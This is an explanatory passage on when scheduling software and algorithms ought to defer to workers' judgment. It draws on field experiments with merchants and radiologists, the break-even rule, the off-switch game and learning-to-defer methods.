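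Mao and colleagues counted couriers as knowing an area if they had already delivered within the same 200-by-200-meter neighborhood. After adjusting for factors such as distance, traffic and the wait at the restaurant, they found that local knowledge saved 3.33 minutes per order. Another 30 days of experience saved 5.10 minutes. Part of the second figure may reflect slower couriers quitting sooner, because the analysis also compares couriers with one another.

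These savings are large for deliveries that averaged only 1.63 kilometers. Some of the knowledge may be about which entrance or elevator to use, since the researchers suggest sharing it through indoor navigation. A platform could also learn from experienced couriers' routes. But even without this information, it can assign the delivery to a courier who knows which elevator is faster.

The researchers simulated three ways of assigning orders. The first minimized distance. The second minimized delivery time and took couriers' knowledge and experience into account. The third also took these into account but maximized customers' future orders, which gave more weight to avoiding late deliveries. In the data, another 10 minutes of lateness reduced a customer's future orders by 2.70 a month, while arriving another 10 minutes early increased them by only 0.74.

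The third method produced about 1.11 more orders per customer per month than the first and 0.72 more than the second. Roughly a third of the gain over the first method came from moving to the second, and the rest from changing the objective. UCLA Anderson Review reports that 89% of deliveries were on time or early under the third method, compared with 73% under the first and 75% under the second.

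These results come from a simulation based on one city's data from 2015. A platform that always sent couriers to familiar streets could also prevent new couriers from learning other streets. It would need to give them some orders on unfamiliar streets, preferably when there is time to spare.

### Do refusals reflect pay or knowledge?

Drivers may decline trips because the pay is low rather than because of local knowledge. Drivers in the airport queues pass over the less lucrative trips, which supports this explanation. Showing the fare in advance also makes it easier to choose by pay.

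But pay doesn't explain every refusal. A woman driver who declines an anonymous man at night may be giving up a good fare. In a study described in UCLA Anderson Review, Masorgo, Dobrzykowski, Tang and Fugate measured how quickly grocery delivery drivers accepted tasks. They considered pay alongside features such as the number of deliveries per mile, and they argue that extra money becomes less effective at higher pay levels. However, they analyzed completed tasks, so we can learn little from the study about tasks that every driver declined.

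The two motives can also overlap. A driver may know that traffic will turn a 15-minute trip into a 40-minute one and decline it because the fare assumes 15 minutes. The driver is declining over pay, but knowing about the traffic would also help the platform set the fare and give the rider a better arrival estimate.

A platform could learn more about why drivers decline requests by varying the fare at random. In a hypothetical example, drivers decline 60% of requests at each of two pickup points. When the platform adds $4, refusals fall to 30% at the first point but only to 55% at the second. Pay therefore explains many of the refusals at the first point and few at the second. The test is imperfect because some drivers will accept a risk they recognize if the fare is high enough.

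The platform could then check how trips from the second point went for the drivers who accepted them. If those drivers took eight minutes longer than predicted to reach the rider, the drivers who declined may have known about an obstacle missing from the map. A higher refusal rate among drivers who had often worked there than among newcomers offered the same fare would be further evidence of local knowledge. If the accepted trips went smoothly and everyone mainly declined the low-paying ones, pay would be the better explanation.

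Asking drivers for a reason would be simpler, but their answers would depend on the consequences of each answer. If "unsafe" protects a driver's record and "fare too low" doesn't, some drivers will choose "unsafe" whatever their real reason. Platforms have biases too. Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed 17 managers from food and grocery delivery platforms and found that workers exploited gaps in the systems and the platforms then closed those gaps. A manager who assumes that every departure from the system's instructions is an attempt to exploit it may block a useful one.

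A platform may reasonably treat refusals over fares differently from other refusals. If drivers decline a trip because of its fare, deferring to them doesn't get the rider a car, but a higher fare might. Uber once let drivers in California set their own fare multipliers, so they could ask for more money without refusing the trip. The company removed the feature, saying in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* that 80% of riders matched with a driver charging above the standard rate declined the higher fare and didn't request another ride.

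Drivers who work as independent contractors can fairly refuse work that pays too little. A platform can also fairly give a bonus to drivers who take the bad trips along with the good ones, because those drivers save riders from waiting. That doesn't justify withholding the bonus from a driver who declines a blocked or dangerous pickup. The refusal may protect the rider as well, and the platform should use the driver's information before it sends another driver.

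The platform should still check drivers' safety claims. Lee and colleagues found that drivers avoided neighborhoods they considered bad, and a driver's sense of danger may come from experience or from prejudice. The platform can act the same night on a report of a fight outside a particular bar, but if drivers routinely decline everyone from one district, its residents could be left without rides.

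## When do overrides beat the scheduler, and when do they make things worse?

A driver may save the rider time by declining a trip when the pickup point is blocked, but a refusal based on a groundless fear needlessly makes the rider wait longer. The two refusals look the same at the time, so an employer deciding whether to allow overrides has to know how they turn out on average. Several large field studies have measured this.

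### The break-even rule

A scheduler should defer to workers in the kinds of cases where their choices, given what they can see, are expected to meet the objective better than its own. If the objective is to reduce how long guests wait, for example, it should defer where workers' choices are expected to lead to shorter waits.

The employer needs to know how well the worker's choices turn out in cases that look the same to the software, including those in which the worker saw nothing unusual. This doesn't require knowing what the worker sees on a given day.

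Suppose an override is right with probability *p*. It gains *G* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, so its expected gain is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a housekeeper's change of order saves guests 20 minutes when it is right and delays them by 10 when it is wrong, it saves time on average as long as the housekeeper is right more than a third of the time. If it saves 10 minutes when it is right but delays them by 40 when it is wrong, the housekeeper has to be right more than 80% of the time. Being right more than half the time is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for overrides to improve results.

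Deciding whether to override also takes time. Suppose the housekeeper thinks for a minute before each of 14 rooms and changes the order twice. As before, a right change gains 20 minutes and a wrong one loses 10, so if half the changes are right, each gains five minutes on average, or ten in total. But the housekeeper spent 14 minutes thinking, so the hotel loses four minutes overall if it values staff time and guests' time equally. Each override was worth making once the housekeeper had thought of it, but the hotel would have done better if the housekeeper had followed the list without stopping to think.

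### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the prediction. Someone who knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out can be right to override it, even if they are no better than the formula at predicting trips to the movies in general.

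A service elevator breakdown is a good workplace equivalent. Breakdowns are too rare for most schedulers to include, but anyone standing in front of the elevator can tell that the next room on another floor will have to wait.

The usual reply is that people find too many broken-leg exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), concluded that when clinicians were free to depart from a statistical prediction, their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Many facts that look like exceptions are already part of the average. The professor's 90% includes evenings with a headache or a pile of exams to grade, and a 30-minute estimate for a hotel room includes some rooms with sand on the floor.

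FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of an automotive parts retailer that found the same tendency. Managers could override a model that recommended which parts each store should stock, and they did so in about 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was right. By the break-even rule, such overrides are worthwhile only if a right one gains about four times as much as a wrong one loses.

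The managers' judgment was more valuable for new products and for parts with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide. It was less valuable when they faced pressure from independent store owners, who worried about cash and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for these stores, they reduced stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. They often removed parts that would probably have sold.

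People can also handle private information badly. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything useful. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 100 and a merchant guesses 60, a merchant who always goes halfway will settle on 80. That is probably too high if the merchant knows that a big customer has left, and probably too low if the merchant has only a hunch. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could better judge whether they knew something it had left out.

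People can get better at judging when to disagree with an algorithm. The same introduction describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. Together they did better than either did alone in all four conditions, and the benefit grew when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that it might be wrong.

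### When is intuition trustworthy?

Unlike a worker with a broken-leg fact, a worker relying on tacit judgment often can't point to the reason for an override. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgment. The environment must offer cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

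Choosing the order in which to clean hotel rooms meets these conditions fairly well. Corridors and carts stay the same, and guests tend to leave at similar times. An attendant who cleans 14 rooms a day makes about 3,000 such choices in 220 working days, and learns within minutes whether a guest has left. But the attendant may never hear that a guest spent 40 minutes in the lobby because of the order chosen. The attendant's intuition therefore deserves more trust about which rooms are free and how long they will take to clean than about which guest can most easily wait.

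Predicting demand is harder. Sales of an established product may be regular, but software can learn those patterns from thousands of stores. Feedback is incomplete, since a merchant who drops a product doesn't find out how many people would have bought it. Nobody has had practice predicting sales of a new product. A merchant may still know about a supplier's advertising plans, but that is private information rather than intuition.

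Judgments of a colleague's speed often fail both conditions. Jobs differ in difficulty, a supervisor sees only some of them, and the supervisor's opinion can affect the results. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he infected them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, a supervisor who thinks an older warehouse worker is slow may give her the awkward jobs, and her numbers will then seem to confirm that opinion.

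A worker's judgment may therefore deserve deference on some decisions but not others. For example, an attendant may be excellent at choosing the order of rooms but poor at guessing how fast a new colleague works.

### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Randomized experiments are the best evidence on whether overrides improve results, because they compare similar cases with and without overrides. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an automobile parts retailer. A software tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it. For each of roughly 4,400 products, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

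The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products in the growth stage but lowered profits on mature and declining products. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has less data to use, while a merchant may have heard from suppliers that demand is about to rise. For a product with years of sales data, the merchant is less likely to know anything the data don't already reflect.

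This retailer would have done better to defer to merchants only on growth products. The average of −5.77% was a good reason to limit overrides rather than abolish them.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that merchants' overrides raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants changed the demand forecast that an algorithm used to set the stock, whereas merchants in the earlier experiment overruled the tool's decision itself.

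That difference may explain part of the reversal. A merchant who knows that demand will rise may not be good at working out how many stores should carry the product. But the two experiments involved different decisions and may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that people should always adjust inputs rather than decisions.

The appendix to the later paper derives how good an adjustment has to be. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the merchant's change to it. The variance of the new error is

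var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The change therefore reduces the variance only if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ var(*η*), so merchants must tend to move the forecast against its error, and strongly enough to outweigh the noise they add. If the forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by 15 leaves it 5 too low, which is an improvement. Cutting it by 25 leaves it 15 too low, which is worse, although the merchant was right about the direction.

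The merchants in this experiment met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. They cut the mean squared error of the forecasts by about 61% for growth products and left it almost unchanged for established products.

The profits were just as uneven. Kesavan and colleagues divided 17,476 products into tenths by their gross profit the year before. The top tenth accounted for about 66% of the net gain from merchants' adjustments, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the four lowest tenths, the software did better alone. Yet merchants didn't concentrate on the products where they could help. They adjusted about 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones.

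Other companies' forecasters have had mixed results too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments typically helped, especially when they were large. Optimism or a wish to have plenty of stock might explain this. A store manager who asks for more staff than the software recommends may have similar motives, so an employer could reasonably want better evidence for adding people than for removing them. But that is an inference from product forecasts, and understaffing causes problems of its own.

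### Managers who changed the labor schedule

The closest study to task scheduling is *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022), which examines a tool that forecasts demand and schedules labor in retail stores. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) describes the study as examining how managers can increase their store's labor productivity by overriding such a tool. The study supports the view that some overrides of labor schedules help, but not that most do. It was still a working paper in 2026, according to the references in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

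Store managers may override these tools often. C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain* puts the override rate at 66% and lists reasons such as competitors' promotions and unexpected customer traffic. It also reports that labor forecasts are off by less than 1% over a year but by up to 50% for a single hour. C5i is an analytics company, and the piece summarizes a webinar with Raman, who advises the company.

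Those hourly errors leave plenty of room for improvement, but a manager can't necessarily reduce them. If the store is busy at three o'clock because a school closed early, a manager who knew about the closure could have added staff. But if 20 customers happened to arrive at once, nobody could have predicted it, and a manager who adds staff at three the next day is reacting to noise.

A manager may also be right to reject a schedule that matches demand perfectly. Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation that inconsistent work schedules can increase lateness and absenteeism. If a tool scatters a cashier's shifts across the week to match demand, the cashier may come late or not at all, leaving the store short of staff. A manager who evens out the shifts is correcting for the tool's objective, which is based on hours scheduled rather than hours worked.

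### Radiologists who reordered their queues

The strongest evidence against letting workers choose their own order comes from a study of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses at a company that reads scans for hospitals. The doctors were supposed to read cases in order of arrival but could pick another from the queue. They did so about 42% of the time, and the average queue had 5.6 cases, according to Local Job Network.

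The doctors favored cases they expected to finish quickly and cases similar to the last one. Both habits slowed them down, though they seem sensible. Reading times rose by 13% when doctors departed from the order, according to Pearson's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*. Without these departures, the company could have saved 2,494 hours a year and increased annual profits by 3%.

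Ibanez and colleagues separated the effect of reordering from the effect of a hard day, because doctors might reorder their queues on hard days, which would make reordering look harmful even if it wasn't. They could do this because the company assigned cases to the queues at random, so chance determined which doctors had a tempting case further down the list.

Overrides probably slowed doctors down because they spent time searching the queue and deciding which case to read next. Doctors did read similar cases faster when those cases happened to arrive in a row, but when they grouped the cases themselves, choosing took more time than the repetition saved. Software could group similar cases in advance and keep the benefit.

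Picking the quickest case was especially inefficient. In the appendix, it also predicted slower reading of the next three cases. The appendix also shows no sign that reordering helped later, since doctors who had often departed from the order weren't any faster on the current case.

Experienced doctors lost less time each time they reordered, but they reordered more often, so an employer shouldn't assume that experienced workers will rarely override the scheduler.

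These results apply less well to a hotel. The radiologists chose among cases on a screen, and the software had much of the information they used, such as the type of scan. A housekeeper who has just watched a guest leave knows something the software doesn't. The housekeeper can also plan a whole floor once in the morning instead of searching a list before every room. The study also measured speed, so a doctor who read an easy scan first because a worried patient was waiting would only appear slow.

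Pay can distort the order as well. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of more than 2.1 million scans, read by 115 radiologists for 62 hospitals. The hospitals had given each scan a priority, but radiologists who chose their own cases favored better-paid work and delayed more urgent scans. Because the radiologist gains from such a choice and the patient bears the loss, more experience wouldn't correct this, but paying the same for equally demanding scans might.

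### Does human knowledge stop helping as data grow?

If people help most where data are scarce, their advantage might disappear as the software collects more data. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) analyzed this mathematically in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*. In their model, an algorithm recommends a number, such as a price, and a person sets a limit on it. A gas station's software might recommend $5.10 a gallon, while the manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The final decision is the lower of the recommendation and the cap.

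The cap matters only when the recommendation exceeds it. A cap that is never below the best price can't make things worse, but a very high cap will rarely help. A cap below the best price does harm whenever the algorithm would have got closer to that price without it.

The same reasoning applies to cleaning times. Suppose a type of room takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The software estimates the average from *n* past cleanings, so its expected squared error is 144/*n*. A supervisor insists that the estimate should never exceed 28 minutes. This cap is two minutes below the true average, so its squared error is 4.

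When few cleanings are on record, even this mistaken cap is useful, because it prevents the software from using a wild estimate such as 38 minutes. Chen and colleagues' conditions imply that the cap improves the estimate with up to 18 past cleanings but not with 36 or more, because the software's error shrinks as records accumulate and the supervisor's stays the same.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human knowledge usually adds nothing once there are enough data. This depends on two assumptions: the algorithm's decisions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, and the person's knowledge doesn't improve in the same way. They identify three situations in which the first assumption fails.

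- The algorithm lacks knowledge of its surroundings. A pricing tool without competitors' prices can keep recommending too high a price however many of its own sales it analyzes.
- The model has the wrong form. It may assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises when it actually falls in a curve.
- The data are contaminated. Reporting or measurement errors can mislead the algorithm, while a person's rule of thumb depends less on any particular record.

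All three can happen in scheduling. A scheduler may have no data on the hotel's elevators, or may use the same work speed for the start and end of an attendant's shift. Amazon managers who hide the hours of extra workers distort the data on how many people a job needs. People sometimes notice such errors. Chen and colleagues cite research on a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, and staff were more likely to override its risk scores when the scores were wrong.

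More data about the past can't replace information about today. Ten years of cleaning records can show how often linen arrives late, but not that it is late this morning. If the hotel starts scanning linen deliveries, the software will have that information too. The housekeeper's advantage therefore depends on both what the hotel records and how much data it has.

### The off-switch game

A scheduler may also be uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of whether a machine with this uncertainty should let a person stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

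A rational person will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. Waiting for the person is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or switching off on its own, and more if *U* could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting.

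Suppose a scheduler can move a housekeeper to another floor, with a 60% chance of saving 10 minutes and a 40% chance of wasting 10. Moving the housekeeper without asking saves two minutes on average. If the housekeeper always knows which moves will save time and agrees only to those, letting the housekeeper decide saves six minutes on average, a gain of four.

If the housekeeper makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad, the average saving falls to 6 − 10*e* minutes. At an error rate of 20%, deferring to the housekeeper still saves two minutes more than moving the housekeeper at once. At 40% the two options save the same amount of time, and above 40% deferring saves less.

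The more confidence a scheduler's moves warrant, the more accurate a worker's overrides must be to improve on them. If 95% of the proposed moves are good, deferring to the housekeeper helps only if the housekeeper is wrong less than 5% of the time. Workers therefore have to be more selective about overriding the software as it improves.

The game leaves out some features of real workplaces. Waiting for the person carries no penalty in the game, whereas the radiologists lost time by choosing. The person also knows the full value of the action, but a housekeeper may know that the linen is late but not that a guest is arriving at 11:30. Finally, the robot's objective is to serve the person who can stop it. A hotel's scheduler is supposed to serve the hotel and its guests, so a housekeeper who refuses a move may be protecting a sore back rather than correcting the schedule. The sore back can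 be a good reason to change the scheduler's objective, but the scheduler shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence that the move would have wasted time.

### Conditions for and against deference

The table lists the main conditions and the evidence or argument for each.

| What to consider | Favors deference | Counts against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The worker sees a decisive fact the software lacks | The software has the same facts | Meehl's broken leg |
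| Past data | Few similar cases, or unreliable records | Many similar cases, accurately recorded | Both retail experiments; Chen and colleagues |
| Practice | Many similar choices with prompt feedback | Slow, missing or self-confirming feedback | Kahneman and Klein |
| Time to choose | One quick decision | Repeated searching through options | Ibanez and colleagues |
| Interests | The worker shares in the losses as well as the gains | The worker gains and someone else loses | Radiologists' pay; independent store owners |
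| Stakes | A right override gains much more than a wrong one loses | A wrong override loses much more than a right one gains | The break-even rule |

These conditions often conflict. When a hotel opens a new wing, the software has no cleaning times for it and the attendants have no experience there. An attendant who finds the linen closet empty should still be able to change the cleaning order, but their guess about how long the new suites take should count for much less until they have cleaned a few.

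High stakes can sometimes justify overriding the software. When the Nevada nurse refused to give fluids to a patient with a dialysis catheter, he risked delaying a treatment she needed, but the fluids might have filled her lungs. If that harm would have been nine times as bad as the delay, refusing was the better choice as long as the chance that he was right exceeded 10%.

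## How can a scheduler learn which decisions to leave to a worker?

Under the break-even rule, a scheduler should defer when workers' choices are likely to turn out better than its own. A manager could list those cases by hand, for example by letting attendants choose the order of all rooms where guests are staying another night. Machine learning can instead identify them from records of past decisions, which helps when there are too many kinds of cases for a manager to review.

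### Deferring when the software is unsure

The simplest method uses only the software's confidence. Many prediction models give a probability with each answer, so an employer can set a threshold, such as 70%, and have the software pass every decision below it to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains the standard version, in which each pass carries a fixed penalty *c* and the model should answer only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. A penalty of 0.3 gives the 70% threshold.

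A fixed penalty treats the person as equally good at every kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows why this matters, using the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model's uncertain answer would have been better.

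The method can also fail when the software is fairly confident. If the software is right 80% of the time about some kind of decision, a 70% threshold will never send those decisions to a worker, even if the worker would be right 92% of the time.

### The learning-to-defer objective

Madras and colleagues proposed taking the person's accuracy into account, which they called learning to defer. Their approach trains a predictor *h*, which gives the software's answer, and a deferral rule *r*, which equals 1 when the software leaves the case to the person and 0 when it answers itself. Both use only *x*, the recorded features of the case. The person gives an answer *m* and may have information that isn't in *x*. The right answer is *y*.

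If every mistake counts equally, the loss to minimize is the average over all cases of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · [*m* ≠ *y*],

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first term counts the software's mistakes when it decides, and the second counts the person's mistakes when it defers. Madras and colleagues proved that confidence-based deferral is the special case in which the person's loss is the same in every case.

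The best rule follows from looking at all the cases that share the same features *x*. If the software decides, it should give the most probable answer, and it will be right with some probability *S*(*x*). If it defers, the person will be right with probability *W*(*x*). The choice for one set of features doesn't affect the loss for any other, so the total is lowest when the software defers wherever

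*W*(*x*) ≥ *S*(*x*).

A scheduler should defer on a case *x* when the worker's probability of being right about that kind of case, *W*(*x*), is at least as high as the software's, *S*(*x*). If deferring takes time worth *c* on the same scale, the condition becomes *W*(*x*) − *c* ≥ *S*(*x*).

In an invented example, a hotel's software must choose which of two rooms an attendant should clean next. Each of four kinds of decisions comes up 100 times.

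| Kind of decision | Software right | Worker right | 70% threshold leaves it to | Best rule leaves it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both guests have checked out | 95% | 85% | Software | Software |
| Guests are staying another night | 60% | 90% | Worker | Worker |
| Both rooms are in a new wing | 60% | 50% | Worker | Software |
| One floor may be short of linen | 80% | 92% | Software | Worker |
| **Right decisions out of 400** | **295** | **317** | **315** | **337** |

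The 70% threshold does slightly worse than leaving every decision to the worker. It defers to the worker on the new wing, where the worker is only guessing, and leaves the linen decisions to the scheduler, although the worker is better at them. The best rule also defers 200 times but gets 22 more decisions right than the threshold does.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. At 85%, the software would defer on everything except the checkouts, and 327 decisions would be right, but the worker would have to make 300 decisions. No threshold can separate decisions about staying guests from decisions about the new wing, because the software's confidence is the same for both.

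### Training the software to complement the worker

An employer could estimate *S* and *W* separately and compare them, but Mozannar and Sontag point out that this can waste a simple model's limited capacity. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on every case fits neither group well. Training the predictor and the deferral rule together lets the model specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

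The loss above is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother one. They treat deferring to the person as one more answer the model can choose. The model gives every answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. Training raises the score of the right answer and, when the person was right, the score for deferring too.

They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this gives the best rule. Each ordinary answer's score becomes its probability of being right divided by 1 + *W*(*x*), and the score for deferring becomes *W*(*x*)/(1 + *W*(*x*)). For the staying guests in the table, the two rooms score 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 and 0.4/1.9 = 0.21, while deferring scores 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the software defers. For the new wing, the rooms score 0.40 and 0.27, while deferring scores 0.33, so the software decides.

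A hotel that buys its scheduler from a vendor probably can't retrain it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) also gives methods with theoretical guarantees for this situation, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the rule for when to defer is learned.

### Leaving part of a schedule open

These methods were designed for separate cases, such as medical images, where one patient's diagnosis doesn't limit the choices for the next, but the decisions in a schedule depend on one another. Suppose a ward has two new patients and two free nurses, one senior and one junior. The software has high confidence in assigning the first patient to the senior nurse, so it does. Its confidence about the second patient is low, so it leaves that decision to the charge nurse. But only the junior nurse is left, so the charge nurse has no choice, even if she can see that the second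 patient needs the senior nurse. To give her a choice, the software would have to leave both assignments open.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, tested CoMatch, a system that deals with part of this problem. The task is to assign 20 patients to ten appointment times, with up to two patients at each. CoMatch chooses a set of assignments that looks best as a whole and leaves the other *b* patients to a person. It learns the best value of *b* by trying different values and gradually favoring those with better results. Since *b* can be as low as 0 or as high as 20, the best split can't be worse on average than the software or the person working alone.

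In one experiment, 800 people recruited online made appointments for a fictional hospital. Each did eight two-minute rounds. The results were best when the software left 18 of the 20 patients to the person. Performance fell slightly when it left more, perhaps because people had too much to do in the time. The best number was 20 for the most successful 40% of participants and 15 for the middle group.

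Leaving 18 of 20 decisions to people would be a poor rule for a real hospital, because the researchers deliberately gave participants more accurate information than the software had about which patients would turn up. The study shows that software can learn how many connected decisions to leave to people. But CoMatch uses its own confidence to choose which ones, so it could leave a person the cases that person is bad at. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues identify this choice as a problem for future work.

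A scheduler that is putting tasks in order can hand over partway through. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, tested this on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A fast model started a route through 50 cities, and a learned rule chose the point from which a slower, more accurate program should finish it. They scored each method on how well it traded off route length against use of the slower program. Compared with handing over at random, the learned rule scored 11.5% better, the best method that handed over whole routes scored about 6% better, and choosing the point by the model's confidence scored worse.

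The "expert" in that experiment was another program, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people finish a plan that software has started. A hotel could still use the same arrangement, with the scheduler setting the order of rooms until the room for an 11:30 arrival is ready, and the attendant ordering the rest.

The timing of a handover matters because some decisions are hard to reverse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, describes the trade-off. Waiting may show whether the system needs help, but an irreversible action in the meantime can rule out better options. For example, if a scheduler consults the charge nurse only after moving a patient to another ward, her advice comes too late to prevent the move.

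### Learning when nobody sees the alternative

In the standard method, the software learns when to defer to a person from past cases that each include the right answer and the person's answer. A scheduler rarely has either. If an attendant cleans room 301 before room 404, the hotel learns how long the guests waited but not how long they would have waited if she had started with room 404.

If a scheduler stops deferring to a worker after a few bad results, an early misjudgment can become permanent. Suppose the software lets a new attendant choose the order of tasks on three mornings, two go badly, and it never lets her choose again. Her record would stay at one out of three. But an attendant who makes the right choice 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of doing that badly or worse on her first three mornings.

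A scheduler can also make the opposite mistake and defer too rarely. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies software that learns whether its answer was right only after it passes the case to an expert and the expert has dealt with it. If the software becomes overconfident about some kind of case, it stops passing those cases on and never gets the feedback that would correct it. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy, which rises toward the true figure as experts' answers come in. At first it defers often, partly to learn.

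A scheduler could do the same with new kinds of tasks, but workers' answers are less reliable than this method requires. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, and they tested the algorithm on mathematical and medical questions with known answers. There is no known answer against which to check an attendant's choice of order.

### Workers with limited time

Supervisors don't have time to make every decision, even if they are better than the software at every kind. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) work out the best policy when each person or model should handle a set share of the cases. For each case, the system takes every candidate's expected accuracy, subtracts a penalty for using that candidate's time, which economists call a shadow price, and picks the candidate with the highest result. Each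 candidate's penalty is the same for every case, but candidates whose time is in greater demand have higher penalties.

In the four-row example, suppose the worker has time for only 100 of the 400 decisions. The worker is 30 percentage points better than the software on staying guests and 12 points better on linen. If the scheduler defers only when the worker's advantage exceeds 20 points, it leaves only the staying guests to the worker. The hotel then gets 325 decisions right, compared with about 300 if it gave the worker 100 decisions at random. The scheduler should choose decisions by how much better the worker is than the software, so even a worker who is very good at checkouts should leave them to the software if it is better.

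Wu and colleagues' algorithm learns the accuracies and the charges as it assigns cases, using only the result from the candidate it chose each time. A candidate's charge rises when they get more than their share of the work and falls when they get less. Everyone therefore keeps getting some cases, which helps prevent the new attendant from being written off after three mornings.

Passing on a fixed share of cases doesn't account for how busy the supervisor is. Saketos and colleagues use a threshold that depends on the number of cases already waiting. The software passes a case to the supervisor if its own chance of being right is below 1 − *M*/*E*, where *E* is the loss from a wrong answer and *M* is the loss from adding one more case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. Suppose a wrong assignment wastes 20 minutes and passing one on uses four. The software should pass on cases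 where it is less than 80% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the four minutes to ten, the threshold falls to 50%.

At the unionized West Coast hotel, where attendants complained that the one dispatcher handling 38 of them was slow to answer, such a rule could have sent her fewer routine requests at busy times. But the rule assumes the expert is always right, so it is still a form of confidence-based deferral. A hotel would also have to estimate where the dispatcher does better than the software.

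### Workers with different skills

When several workers are available, the software can estimate each one's accuracy on each kind of case and send each case to the worker with the highest estimate. This can overload the most skilled people. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that in many real settings, a small group of experts gets a disproportionate share of the cases. One remedy is to limit each worker's caseload, which also gives less experienced workers some practice.

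A worker's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) presents a method that uses the results of an expert's recent decisions to predict how reliable the next one will be. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to changes better than earlier methods. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models fatigue directly, but the fatigue is simulated. Both methods would be harder to use for scheduling, where the result of a decision may not be known until the shift is over. Scoring hotel attendants' decisions hour by hour would also mean monitoring them more closely, and a scheduled break might do more good.

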